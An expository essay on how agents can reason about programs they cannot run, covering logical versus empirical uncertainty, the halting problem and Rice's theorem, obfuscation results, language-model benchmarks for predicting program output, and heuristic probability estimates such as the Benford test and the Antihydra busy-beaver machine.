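# Source-code uncertainty: how agents should reason about programs they cannot run

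## Knowing a program's code without knowing its output

Source code uncertainty is an agent's uncertainty about which program it, or some other agent, is running. In the closely related problem of logical uncertainty, the agent has a program's whole text but does not know what the program will print. Logicians, game theorists and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers) have worked on both. The work matters in practice because no reasoner with limited time can run every computation that matters to it, so it must hold beliefs about some computations it has not run.

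An onlooker has read a program that computes the 87,653rd digit of pi and prints "even" or "odd" to report its parity, but she has never worked out that digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares this case with one in which she again knows the program, but its input depends on a coin toss she did not see. Suppose this second program prints "even" for heads and "odd" for tails. She would probably give fifty-fifty odds in both cases. But given enough time, she could work out the digit of pi by reasoning alone, whereas no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed.

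In another variant she does not know the program at all. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe a sealed box with one chute going in and two coming out. A ball dropped into the box passes through a Rube Goldberg machine (an absurdly complicated contraption) and emerges from one of the two output chutes. One reasoner cannot say which chute because she does not know what machine is in the box. Another has the blueprints and understands every lever, but she cannot say either, because tracing the ball's path is more work than she can do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their paper on the subject, gives a software version of the second case, in which the reasoner knows the programming language and the program but not the output.

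### Three questions

In *Three questions about source code uncertainty*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 24 July 2014, the pseudonymous member cousin_it asked the questions that organise this subject. The first was "Am I uncertain about my own source code?" The second was, if so, "what kind of uncertainty is that?", with "logical", "indexical" and "something else" as the candidates. The third was "What is the mathematically correct way for me to handle such uncertainty?" The puzzle arose from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Decision theorists often discuss programs that know their own source code, and cousin_it could not see how the theorists' results carry over to people, or to programs that do not know theirs. Acknowledging the difficulty, cousin_it wrote that even a tenth of an answer to one question would be welcome.

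The three questions were posed about an agent that lacks its own source code, but they also apply to code the agent has read. The onlooker is uncertain about the pi program's output, so we can ask what kind of uncertainty this is and how she should handle it. Not knowing a program's code is easily confused with not knowing its output, since either can leave someone unable to predict what the program will do, but each can occur without the other. A person who has watched a vending machine for a week may predict it perfectly without knowing what code it runs, and an agent with a complete printout of its own code may be unable to say what it will decide tomorrow. A reasoner who lacks the code needs information, while one who has the code needs time to compute.

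### Terms

A program is a finite text of instructions in a language whose rules determine what the machine does at each step. Source code is that text as the program's author wrote it. The input is the data the machine starts with, and the output is what it has printed when it halts, or stops. Some programs never halt. Programs that toss coins also fit this definition if the tosses count as part of the input.

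A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a formal language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. If a program halts, writing out each step of its run and justifying it by the rules of the programming language gives a formal proof that the program produces its output. The onlooker's pen-and-paper calculation of the 87,653rd digit would, with some tidying, be such a proof.

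Uncertainty about a program then comes in several sorts, which the rest of the discussion needs to keep apart.

*Empirical uncertainty* is not knowing a fact that only observation can settle, such as how the coin fell or what machine is in the sealed box. (Soares and Fallenstein say "environmental".)

*Logical uncertainty* is not knowing what follows from what one already knows. The parity of the pi digit is the standard example.

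*Indexical uncertainty* is not knowing which of several agents in a fully described world one is. Suppose a laboratory runs the same program with the same input on two machines, one in Oslo and one in Lima, and the program's data include a complete and accurate inventory of both rooms. The inventory does not settle whether "this" run is the one in Oslo, and no further calculation from it will, because both runs would make the same calculation and get the same result.

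Most real situations mix these kinds of uncertainty. In poker, which cards the opponent holds is an empirical question, while which hands she could make from a given set of cards is a logical one. A slow player who knows the rules perfectly may still be working out the logical question when his turn comes. Ignorance of the program in someone else's sealed box seems clearly empirical, since one could open the box. It is much less clear whether ignorance of one's own program is also empirical, and the people who replied to cousin_it gave reasons for all three readings.

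### Why probability theory has no room for the doubt

Probability is the obvious tool for any sort of uncertainty, and it works well for the coin. The onlooker assigns a probability of one half to heads, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it when she observes new evidence. The same method fails immediately for the digit of pi.

Start with a basic law. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

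if A ⇒ B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

The ace of spades is a spade, so drawing a spade is at least as likely as drawing the ace of spades. More generally, B can be true with or without A, so P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A). When A implies B, "A and B" is true exactly when A is, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). Probabilities cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A).

Now let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and suppose that φ is in fact true. Then a finite calculation establishes it, and so there is a formal proof of φ from the axioms of arithmetic. A statement that the axioms prove holds in every case the axioms allow, and therefore in every case in which 1 + 1 = 2. So

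(1 + 1 = 2) ⇒ φ, and therefore P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ).

The onlooker is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so she must also be certain of φ. If the digit is odd instead, the same argument applies to the denial of φ, and she must give φ probability 0. Either way, she cannot give φ the probability of one half that seemed sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues give the argument for the claim that the digit is a 7, but it applies to every claim about what a known program prints on a known input, provided the program halts.

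The argument shows that ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. I doubt that this idealisation is harmless here, because it removes the uncertainty under study. The onlooker also cannot apply the laws of probability in practice, even if she wants to obey them. They require her to assign each possible output a probability of either 0 or 1, and she cannot find out which without doing the calculation.

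Being unable to work out what a program prints also makes it harder to answer empirical questions. Suppose the onlooker has narrowed the sealed box down to ten candidate programs, and the box prints "odd". To apply Bayes' theorem, she needs the probability of that output under each candidate. For a program without randomness, that probability is 1 or 0, and she learns which by working out what the program prints. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that one cannot evaluate the probability of evidence given a hypothesis without knowing what the hypothesis implies. So if she cannot work out what the ten programs do, she cannot properly learn from the box, however long she watches it.

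Mathematicians meet the same obstacle. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues say this result tempted them to believe more strongly in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs lie exactly two apart. Most people would find that reasonable. But if the axioms settle the conjecture, its probability was always 0 or 1, and Zhang's theorem, which also follows from the axioms, could not have changed it.

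Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) treats probability as the logic of degrees of belief rather than their psychology, which makes the problem hard to dismiss as merely a human failing. In 2015, MIRI reported that there was still no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

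### Two objections

LessWrong has an example of how ignoring the law and saying one half anyway can go wrong. Someone offers the onlooker a bet on the parity of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). She gives one half to each of the statements "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd". One of them is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that she will win a billion dollars. So she has a one-half chance of a billion dollars, and ought to pay up to 500 million dollars for the bet.

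This is absurd, because the false parity implies equally well that she will lose a billion dollars. The calculation therefore gives no reason to take the bet or to refuse it. The trouble comes from treating a contradictory case as possible and then drawing every consequence from it. But a reasoner who gives both parities some weight has to treat one contradictory case as possible. Soares and Fallenstein speak of "logically impossible" possibilities, and ask what they are and how much probability each should get. A coin raises neither question, since a world in which it fell the other way contains no contradiction.

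The other objection is that the distinction is overdrawn. *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, a post on the same forum, compares the digit of pi with a coin in an opaque box and argues that one theory could cover both, because in each case the uncertainty depends on the reasoner's means. More computing power would reveal the digit but not the coin, which would take a device for seeing through the box. Reasoners also give some probability to falsehoods outside mathematics, as when someone who can't see the coin gives some probability to "tails" although it shows heads.

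The onlooker may well treat the two cases alike when placing a single bet, and a theory that ruled this out would be suspect. But the objection does not repair the derivation. "The coin shows tails" is consistent with everything she knows, so probability theory allows her to give it a probability of one half. One of the two parities is inconsistent with what she knows, so the theory requires her to give it zero. A single theory for both cases would have to drop or weaken the law that produces this result, and its proponents would have to explain what replaces it.

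### What stops an agent from running the program

Uncertainty about a program's output matters less when an agent can run the program, as it often can. A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of pi in a moment, so an onlooker who has one needn't stay in doubt. In other cases, the agent can't settle the question by running the program.

The most common obstacle is that the program would take too long to run. Every known method of computing the googolth digit of pi takes an astronomical number of steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 10⁸² seconds to perform a googol of them, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A program's length doesn't indicate how long it will run. A short program could search every text of fewer than a googol symbols for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the primes, and print "found"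 or "not found". A competent programmer could understand this program completely in an afternoon, but nobody knows which of its two outputs is logically impossible. The same obstacle arises on a much smaller scale when an agent has an hour to choose among a thousand plans and simulating each one would take an hour.

Some programs may never halt. Consider one that checks in turn whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and halts at the first that is not. If it halts, it has refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program runs for ever, but an agent watching it can never learn this from the run alone, because even after a trillion successful checks the next number might fail. A faster computer would check more numbers in the same time, but there would always be more left to check.

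A different obstacle, circularity, arises when the program's behaviour depends on the agent trying to predict it. Suppose two shops set their prices with software, and each program runs the other's source code to get its price, then charges a dollar less. The first program starts the second, which starts a new copy of the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs a price. This happens even though both programs are short and each has full access to the other's code. A faster computer wouldn't help, because it would only start more copies per second. An agent can cause the same problem by itself if it tries to reach a decision by first running its own code to see what it will decide.

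## What reading the code can and cannot settle

An agent that cannot run a program may still learn a good deal by reading it. How much it can learn depends on the program, as three short examples show.

### Three programs

The *adder* starts with a total of zero, adds 1, then 2, then 3 and so on up to 10¹⁰⁰, and prints the total. No machine will ever finish a googol additions, but the onlooker can have the output in a minute. She notices that after n passes through the loop the total is n(n + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when n and the total are both 0. If it is true after n passes, the next pass adds n + 1, and

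n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is the same formula with n + 1 in place of n. So it holds after every pass, including the last. Putting in 10¹⁰⁰ for n gives 5 × 10¹⁹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹⁹, and the program would print this as a 5, ninety-nine zeros, another 5 and ninety-nine more zeros.

An invariant is a relation that every pass of a loop preserves. Here it makes the onlooker as certain of the output as if she had watched the whole run, but most loops have no invariant from which the output follows so easily.

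The *perfect-number search* is harder to settle by reading the code. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 and 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The program goes through the odd numbers from 3 upwards, adds up the smaller divisors of each, and prints the first perfect number it finds, then halts. Every perfect number found so far is even.

The onlooker can tell from the code that if the program halts, an odd perfect number exists and the program has printed the smallest one. She can also predict everything she will see the program do in her lifetime. Mathematicians have proved that any odd perfect number is greater than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so the program will still be running long after she dies. But nobody knows whether it ever halts. As with the Goldbach program, no run could show that it never halts, and the usual axioms of mathematics may not be enough to prove it either.

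A predictor is any program that receives another program's text and outputs "yes" or "no" as its forecast of what that program will print. The *inverter* runs a given predictor on the inverter's own text and prints the opposite of the forecast.

A program can contain its own text by an old trick, which this English instruction demonstrates: write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys the instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. A programmer can do the same in code.

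The inverter prints "no" if the predictor outputs "yes", and "yes" if the predictor outputs "no". If the predictor never outputs anything, the inverter prints nothing, and there is no forecast. So the predictor must fail on this program. A better predictor or a faster computer would not help, because the argument applies however the predictor works.

Yet another predictor can easily forecast what the inverter will do. It could run the original predictor on the inverter's text and reverse the forecast. Someone could then write a new inverter against this second predictor, and so on. Every predictor fails on some inverter that a different predictor can forecast correctly.

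### Turing's theorem

A small change to the inverter shows that a halting tester cannot exist. Such a tester would be a program that takes any program's text, always outputs "halts" or "runs for ever" after a finite time, and is never wrong. If we had one, we could write an inverter that runs the tester on the inverter's own text, loops endlessly if the output is "halts", and halts if the output is "runs for ever". The tester would be wrong either way. Alan Turing proved this theorem in a paper published in 1937.

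The theorem rules out a method that always gives an answer, is always right, and works for every program. Dropping any one of these requirements makes a method possible. For example, a tester that runs the program and outputs "halts" if it halts is never wrong, but it never answers for programs that run forever. A tester that handles only programs without loops or recursion can always be right, since all of them halt.

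Turing's theorem also doesn't explain why it is hard to tell whether the perfect-number search halts. For any single program, there is a trivial tester that gives the right answer. One tester always outputs "halts", another always outputs "runs for ever", and one of the two is correct about the perfect-number search. We don't know which because of a gap in number theory. The theorem matters only when someone wants a single method for all programs.

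### Questions other than halting

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. His theorem concerns yes/no questions whose answers depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs, if anything, for each input. If the answer to such a question is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no method answers it correctly for every program.

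No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "odd". If one could, we could use it to find out whether any other program halts. We would write a new program that runs the other one with its display switched off and then prints "odd". The new program prints "odd" exactly when the other one halts, so the checker would also be a general test for halting, which cannot exist.

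Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines. It also does not cover whether a program halts within a million steps, because two programs with the same outputs can take different numbers of steps. Anyone can answer that question by running the program for up to a million steps.

If an agent considered only programs that finish by a known deadline, it could perhaps learn what they do by running them. An agent without the resources to run them needs a faster way to predict the result, and the *time hierarchy theorem* implies that one doesn't always exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that machines with enough extra time can solve problems that they could not solve before. For example, some yes/no problems can be solved in about n² steps on an input of length n, but not in about n steps.

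The proof uses the inverter again, this time with a time limit. The inverter runs a fast predictor on the inverter's own case for as long as the predictor is supposed to need, then prints the opposite of the prediction. It finishes only somewhat later than the predictor does. So no predictor can forecast every program correctly in far less time than the program takes to run, because it would fail on this one.

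So the theorem rules out a method that gets every program right on every input and is faster than running them by a factor that keeps growing as runs get longer. It allows fixed speedups. On Turing machines, the idealised computers for which theorists usually prove such results, one can make almost any program a hundred times faster, apart from the time it takes to read the input, by packing many symbols into one. Particular programs can also have a growing speedup. The formula for the adder saves more and more time as the upper limit rises, which is consistent with the theorem because the formula works only for the adder.

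### What the theorems leave open

An agent can still make good predictions about the programs it actually meets. Each theorem shows that no method can succeed in every case, and each proof constructs a case to make the method fail. Payroll systems and chess engines don't contain a copy of the agent predicting them. People also tend to write programs whose behavior they and their colleagues can predict.

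The theorems don't guarantee good predictions either. Cryptographers design functions so that no reader will find a shortcut, and for many of them nobody has found one so far. An agent whose source code is public may also have rivals with a strong incentive to write an inverter against it, perhaps one that reacts to a stated probability instead of a "yes" or "no". How well an agent can predict depends on which programs it faces, and theorems about all programs don't determine which those are.

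### What the text gives that tests do not

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; preliminary version 2001) gives a precise sense in which source code is useful for more than running it. The halting problem and Rice's theorem can leave the opposite impression, but the paper calls that inference highly speculative.

Someone reading a program's code can see details that have nothing to do with its behaviour, which a tester, who can only choose inputs and look at the outputs, would miss. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* gives the example of a credit card number in a comment, which the machine ignores. A careful author can delete the comment. But if the program prints the number when given the input 0, no rewriting that preserves its behaviour can hide the number, because a tester could also find it by trying 0.

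Suppose a *lockbox* program contains two secret strings, a and b, each 128 bits long. It outputs b if the input is a, and a row of zeros for any other input. A tester, who can only run the program, would have to find one input out of about 3 × 10³⁸, so in practice she only sees zeros. Someone who reads the code can find both secrets, but perhaps only because the author didn't disguise them. Barak and colleagues asked whether an author can always scramble a program into a "virtual black box", from which a reader can't efficiently work out anything that a tester couldn't.

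They prove that this is impossible, using a second program, the *checker*, that contains the same two secrets. The checker takes a program's text as input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 if not. However cleverly both programs are scrambled, a reader who has their texts can feed the scrambled lockbox to the scrambled checker and get 1. If someone had swapped the lockbox for a dummy that always outputs zeros, she would have got 0. So she can tell a real lockbox from a dummy, even if she never learns a or b.

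A tester cannot do this, because she can send inputs to the lockbox and to the checker but has no text of the lockbox to send. To get a 1 out of the checker, she would have to write a program that turns a into b without knowing a or b. A reader can still do it when the code is scrambled, because a scrambled lockbox must still turn a into b, which is all the checker requires.

Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one, with a switch that selects between them, so that the result holds for a single program. They also give a more elaborate construction, which works if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends). It produces programs whose original source anyone can reconstruct from any other program with the same behaviour, though a tester cannot guess even one particular bit of that source noticeably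 better than by tossing a coin.

Barak and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, some questions about the behaviour of programs in a restricted collection are easy to answer from the code but not from tests. For such collections, this rules out a time-based version of Rice's theorem, under which any question about behaviour that is easy to answer from the code is also easy to answer from tests. They leave open whether that version holds when the question covers all programs.

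The theorem shows that for some functions, the text of any program that computes them reveals more than its outputs do, though the paper calls its own example "somewhat contrived". For many ordinary functions, the text adds nothing. If an onlooker knows that a program adds a fixed number to its input, one test is enough to find the number. But each test covers only one input, while an argument from the text, like the one about the adder, can cover an unlimited number of cases. An agent that can read an opponent's code may therefore be able to prove things about it that no amount of watching would establish.

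### How well readers predict in practice

Recent measurements of prediction without execution mostly concern language models. CRUXEval, a test of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, is relatively easy because it includes only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could solve mentally, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on records of programs running, predicts 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs correctly. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them contest solutions, with no tools allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort performed best. It correctly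 predicted 93.0% of final outputs on inputs that produced shorter runs, and 77.0% when the same programs had inputs that produced longer runs. It correctly predicted the values of certain variables partway through the longer runs 65.5% of the time. Over all the tasks it scored 74.8%, against 25.2% with reasoning at the minimum setting. On one library routine, tested with 30 different inputs, it gave 6 correct answers out of 120, and the other six model settings gave none. Longer runs were clearly harder, but the inputs that produced them also changed the arithmetic and the paths through the code, so length may not be the only reason. In a small side trial, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a helpful invariant for each of 12 difficult programs. Its correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 under one answer format and stayed at 24 under another, which is not a reliable gain.

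Predicting whether a program halts looks harder in theory, but models do it well on programs from an established contest. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 contest for software verification tools. The models had to decide whether each program halts on all inputs or can run for ever on some. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that always halt and 0.97 for the others. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The contest's scoring deducts 32 points for wrongly declaring that a program always halts, and nothing for "unknown". When the researchers sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" wherever the verdicts conflicted, GPT-5 scored 3,520 out of a possible 4,079, compared with 3,685 for the best specialised tool. These results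 don't conflict with Turing's theorem, since nobody wrote the programs to defeat GPT-5. Each program also came with a known correct answer, so the collection could not include anything like the perfect-number search. Scores fell as programs got longer. For programs that can run for ever, the contest also requires a description of an endless run that a separate tool can check, and GPT-5 supplied a valid one in only 41% of the cases where its verdict was right.

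## Estimating an output by treating unknown steps as random

A reader who can't run a program or prove what it prints may still have good reason to think one output is more likely than another. The usual method is to treat the steps she can't follow as random and work out the rest exactly.

### The first digit of an enormous number

Up-arrow notation continues the series that leads from multiplication to powers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. Two arrows mean repeated powers, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it. With n arrows, the rules are

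3↑¹k = 3ᵏ, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3, and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is already a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 levels.

A short program could compute 3↑ⁿ3 for a given n and print "yes" if the first digit is 1 and "no" otherwise. It prints "no" for n = 1 and n = 2, where the first digits are 2 and 7. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) say in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* that we will probably never know the answer for n = 3. They also say that the only reasonable quick estimate of the probability of "yes" for n above 2 is log₁₀2, or about 0.301.

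The number comes from the fact that every 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3. A power 3ᵐ starts with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of m × log₁₀3 is less than log₁₀2, or about 0.301. For 3⁹ = 19,683, the product is about 4.294, and its fractional part, 0.294, is below that limit. Because log₁₀3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as m runs through the whole numbers, so 30.1% of all powers of 3 start with a 1. This is a case of Benford's law, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Nobody has proved that the law also holds for the powers of the form 3↑ⁿ3, which are a vanishingly small share of all powers of 3, but there is no known reason why it shouldn't.

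A method of assigning probabilities passes the *Benford test* if it runs within a time limit and its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀2 (about 0.301) as n grows. The limit can be generous, since calculating the digit directly eventually takes longer than any limit the test allows. A programmer could cheat by hard-coding 0.301, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general test, which requires them to specify when a frequency is the right probability.

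A probability can match how often a statement is true and still be a poor forecast. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, so "7ⁿ ends in 1" is true for a quarter of all n. A forecaster who always gave it a probability of one quarter would match that frequency but miss the simple rule that the statement is true exactly when n is a multiple of 4. So 0.301 is the best probability for the Benford statements only if no quick rule picks out cases in which a leading 1 is more or less common than usual.

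Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take an infinite set of statements, each of them provable or refutable, that a program can recognise within the time limit. Let W be any program, k bits long, that selects some of these statements, again within the time limit. Let r be the fraction of provable statements among the first m that W selects. The set is an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if there is a single constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upwards,

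|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as m grows, so any rule that selects infinitely many statements selects true ones with frequency p in the long run. It shrinks just slowly enough to allow for chance variation, so if a coin with bias p decided which statements were true, the set would meet the condition with probability 1. The factor k allows larger deviations for longer programs, because a long program can contain a list of early true statements.

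The algorithm passes the general test. For the statement numbered N, it tries the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each candidate, it goes through the short programs Y that accept the statement, and for each Y it looks for a short program X that also accepts it. X should make the candidate close to the proportion of true statements among the earlier ones that both programs accept and the algorithm has had time to settle. The algorithm outputs the candidate whose worst result across all Y is best. It is impractical because it runs through every pair of short programs for every candidate, and the proof that it passes the test covers only its behavior in the limit. The proof applies to the Benford statements only if they form an irreducible pattern, which is conjectured but not proved. Logical inductors, developed later, also learn the frequency of true statements in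 such patterns.

### Antihydra

A program that computes the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 will eventually halt, but the same method can give a probability that a program halts when this is unknown. The best-known example comes from the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a Turing machine of a given size can run before it halts. To solve it for machines with six rules, researchers must find out which of those machines halt. In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Brubaker counts 1,618 machines for which this was still unknown when he wrote. One of them is Antihydra, which a contributor called mxdys reported in June 2024.

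BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short Python program that halts if and only if the machine does. It keeps two numbers, h, which starts at 8, and a counter c, which starts at 0. In each round, c rises by 2 if h is even and falls by 1 if h is odd. Then h grows by half of itself, rounded down. The program halts if c ever reaches −1. In the first eight rounds, h takes the values

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135,

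and c moves to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 10. To halt, the program must at some point have met more than twice as many odd values of h as even ones.

We can treat each parity as the toss of a fair coin, and there is some reason to do so. The lowest k binary digits of the starting value fix the first k parities, and each of the 2ᵏ settings of those digits gives a different sequence of parities. So if the starting value were chosen at random from 2ᵏ consecutive numbers, the first k parities would behave exactly like k fair tosses. But Antihydra always starts at 8, which is 1000 in binary, with only 0s above those digits, so this argument doesn't show that its later parities look like coin tosses.

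Let r be the chance, on the coin assumption, that the counter ever falls to one below its present value. With probability 1/2 it does so on the next round. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by one three times over. Each of those falls has probability r, and they are independent because the tosses are. So

r = 1/2 + r³/2, or r³ − 2r + 1 = 0.

The left side of the second equation factors into (r − 1)(r² + r − 1). We can discard the solution r = 1 because the counter gains half a point per round on average, so it has some chance of never falling below its starting value. The only other solution between 0 and 1 is r = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. If the counter starts at 100, it must fall by one 101 times over for the program to halt, which has a probability of 0.618¹⁰¹, or about 10⁻²¹.

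The real counter is far higher than 100. Enthusiasts have run the rule for 2³⁸ rounds (about 275 billion), which brought the counter above 2³⁷, close to the average the coin model gives. From there the chance of halting is less than 0.618 to the power 2³⁷, which has more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point. The busy beaver community calls such a machine "probviously" non-halting. Machines whose halting depends on a hard problem of this kind are called *Cryptids*. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, all but one of the known Cryptids had been classified by February 2026 as probviously halting or probviously non-halting, using similar arguments.

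None of this proves that Antihydra runs forever. A rule fixes the parities, and no one has shown that evens and odds balance even roughly in the long run. Some undiscovered regularity could make odd values more common after the first trillion rounds. BusyBeaverWiki relates the question to Mahler's Z-number problem, which is also unsolved and concerns the fractional parts of multiples of (3/2)ⁿ. The tiny probability of halting assumes that the coin model is right, so it shouldn't be taken as the overall probability that Antihydra halts. A sensible person would give the model a much larger chance of being wrong, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion, so nearly all of their remaining doubt about Antihydra should be doubt about the model.

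### What a long run without halting shows

Antihydra's long run is strong evidence that it will never halt, because the counter is now so far from −1. If the counter were near 5 after 275 billion rounds, the coin model would still give the program about a one in eighteen chance of halting. The model itself would also look suspect, since it predicts an average counter value of 137 billion by then. Often, though, an observer knows only that a program has run for a long time without halting.

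Bayes' theorem tells her what to make of this if she can supply two numbers. Let q be the probability she gave beforehand to the program's never halting, and let F be the probability that a program of this kind, if it halts at all, runs for longer than the time that has passed. The probability that it will still halt is then

(1 − q)F / (q + (1 − q)F).

If q is one half and F is one in a thousand, this comes to 1 in 1,001. Experience gives her a fair idea of F for office software that has hung for a day, but it is hard to see how she could estimate F for a program she knows nothing about.

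In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay start from the observation that a halting program also describes its own running time, since one can add a step counter and have it print the count. So an N-bit program can only stop after a number of steps that can be described in not much more than N bits. Few large numbers can be described so briefly. There are at most 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so they have at most 2ᴺ running times among them, but there are 2⁹⁹⁹ numbers with a thousand binary digits. Calude and Stay prove that after a computable time somewhat above 2²ᴺ, the moments at which an N-bit program could still stop become increasingly rare, until they make up a vanishing share of all moments.

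That fact doesn't make halting improbable, because a program needs only one moment at which to stop. To get a probability, they postulate a computable distribution over running times. They then prove that for any k one can compute a time T such that a program that hasn't stopped by T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever stopping. This result depends mostly on the postulate, since any distribution over running times gives little weight to very long ones, which makes F small by assumption.

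The postulated distribution also cannot be the true distribution of running times over all N-bit programs. If it were, we could compute a time after which fewer than one in 2ᴺ of these programs would still go on to halt. Since there are only 2ᴺ of them, none would halt after that time. We could then test whether any given program halts by running it until that time, but Turing proved that no general halting test exists.

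Calude and Stay also acknowledge that the result depends on which machine's steps one counts. One can design a machine on which a test of the Riemann hypothesis is one bit long and the waiting time is tiny. On a machine not contrived in this way, the waiting time is impractically long. They cite a 3,484-bit program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, for which the threshold would be more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ steps. Someone who has watched that program run for a year should probably base her belief about whether it will halt on what number theory suggests about the sums it hasn't yet checked, and give little independent weight to how long it has run.

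### The presumption of independence

The Benford and Antihydra estimates depend on someone spotting what to treat as random. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a single program could make such estimates for any quantity. They work from one rule, which they credit to the mathematician Terence Tao. The rule applies when we have estimates for X and Y but know nothing about how they are related. We then estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, and revise this if someone points out a connection.

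Their example from computing is SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function whose output is 256 bits long. Does any 256-bit input make it print 256 zeros? Nobody can try all the inputs. But if we treat the inputs to each operation inside the function as independent, every output bit comes out as a fair coin. A given input then yields all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one of them does it is

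1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e,

or about 63%. An argument that moved this estimate much would be big news in cryptography.

Christiano and colleagues are looking for a program, which they call a *heuristic estimator*, that takes an expression for a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a number. With no arguments it returns a default guess, and each new argument may change the estimate. They compare it with a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and, if the proof fails, gives no information about whether the statement is true.

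They want such estimators to behave like averages. The estimate for a constant should be that constant, and the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate for that quantity should not be negative. Adding irrelevant arguments, or repeating or reordering relevant ones, should not change the estimate. If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product should be the product of their estimates. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all these conditions.

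Treating unknown steps as independent can give a wrong estimate. For example, one small circuit has three input bits and two intermediate bits, and outputs 1 when exactly one of the intermediate bits is 1. Each intermediate bit is 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two bits share an input and so tend to agree. Given an argument for this correlation, the estimate should fall.

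### A case where the estimate misleads

The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive whole numbers, so a program that searches for one will never halt. But the naive estimate, which treats the unknown steps as random, gives a probability of 1 that the program halts.

Fix a, and ask whether a³ + b³ is a cube for some b no larger than a. The sum lies between a³ and 2a³, a range of a³ whole numbers. It contains a numbers of the form a³ + b³ and about 0.26a cubes. If numbers of the two kinds fall independently of each other, the expected number of coincidences is

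a × 0.26a / a³ = 0.26/a.

The sum of this over all a grows without limit, though very slowly. The estimate is therefore that infinitely many solutions exist, with probability 1, and that about three have a and b below a million. A search up to a million finds none, which had about a 5% chance under the independence assumption. Christiano and colleagues take this as a hint, though not a decisive one, that something is wrong.

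The independence assumption fails because solutions for different values of a depend on each other. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one that is not a multiple of it, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Anyone who learns this should lower the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

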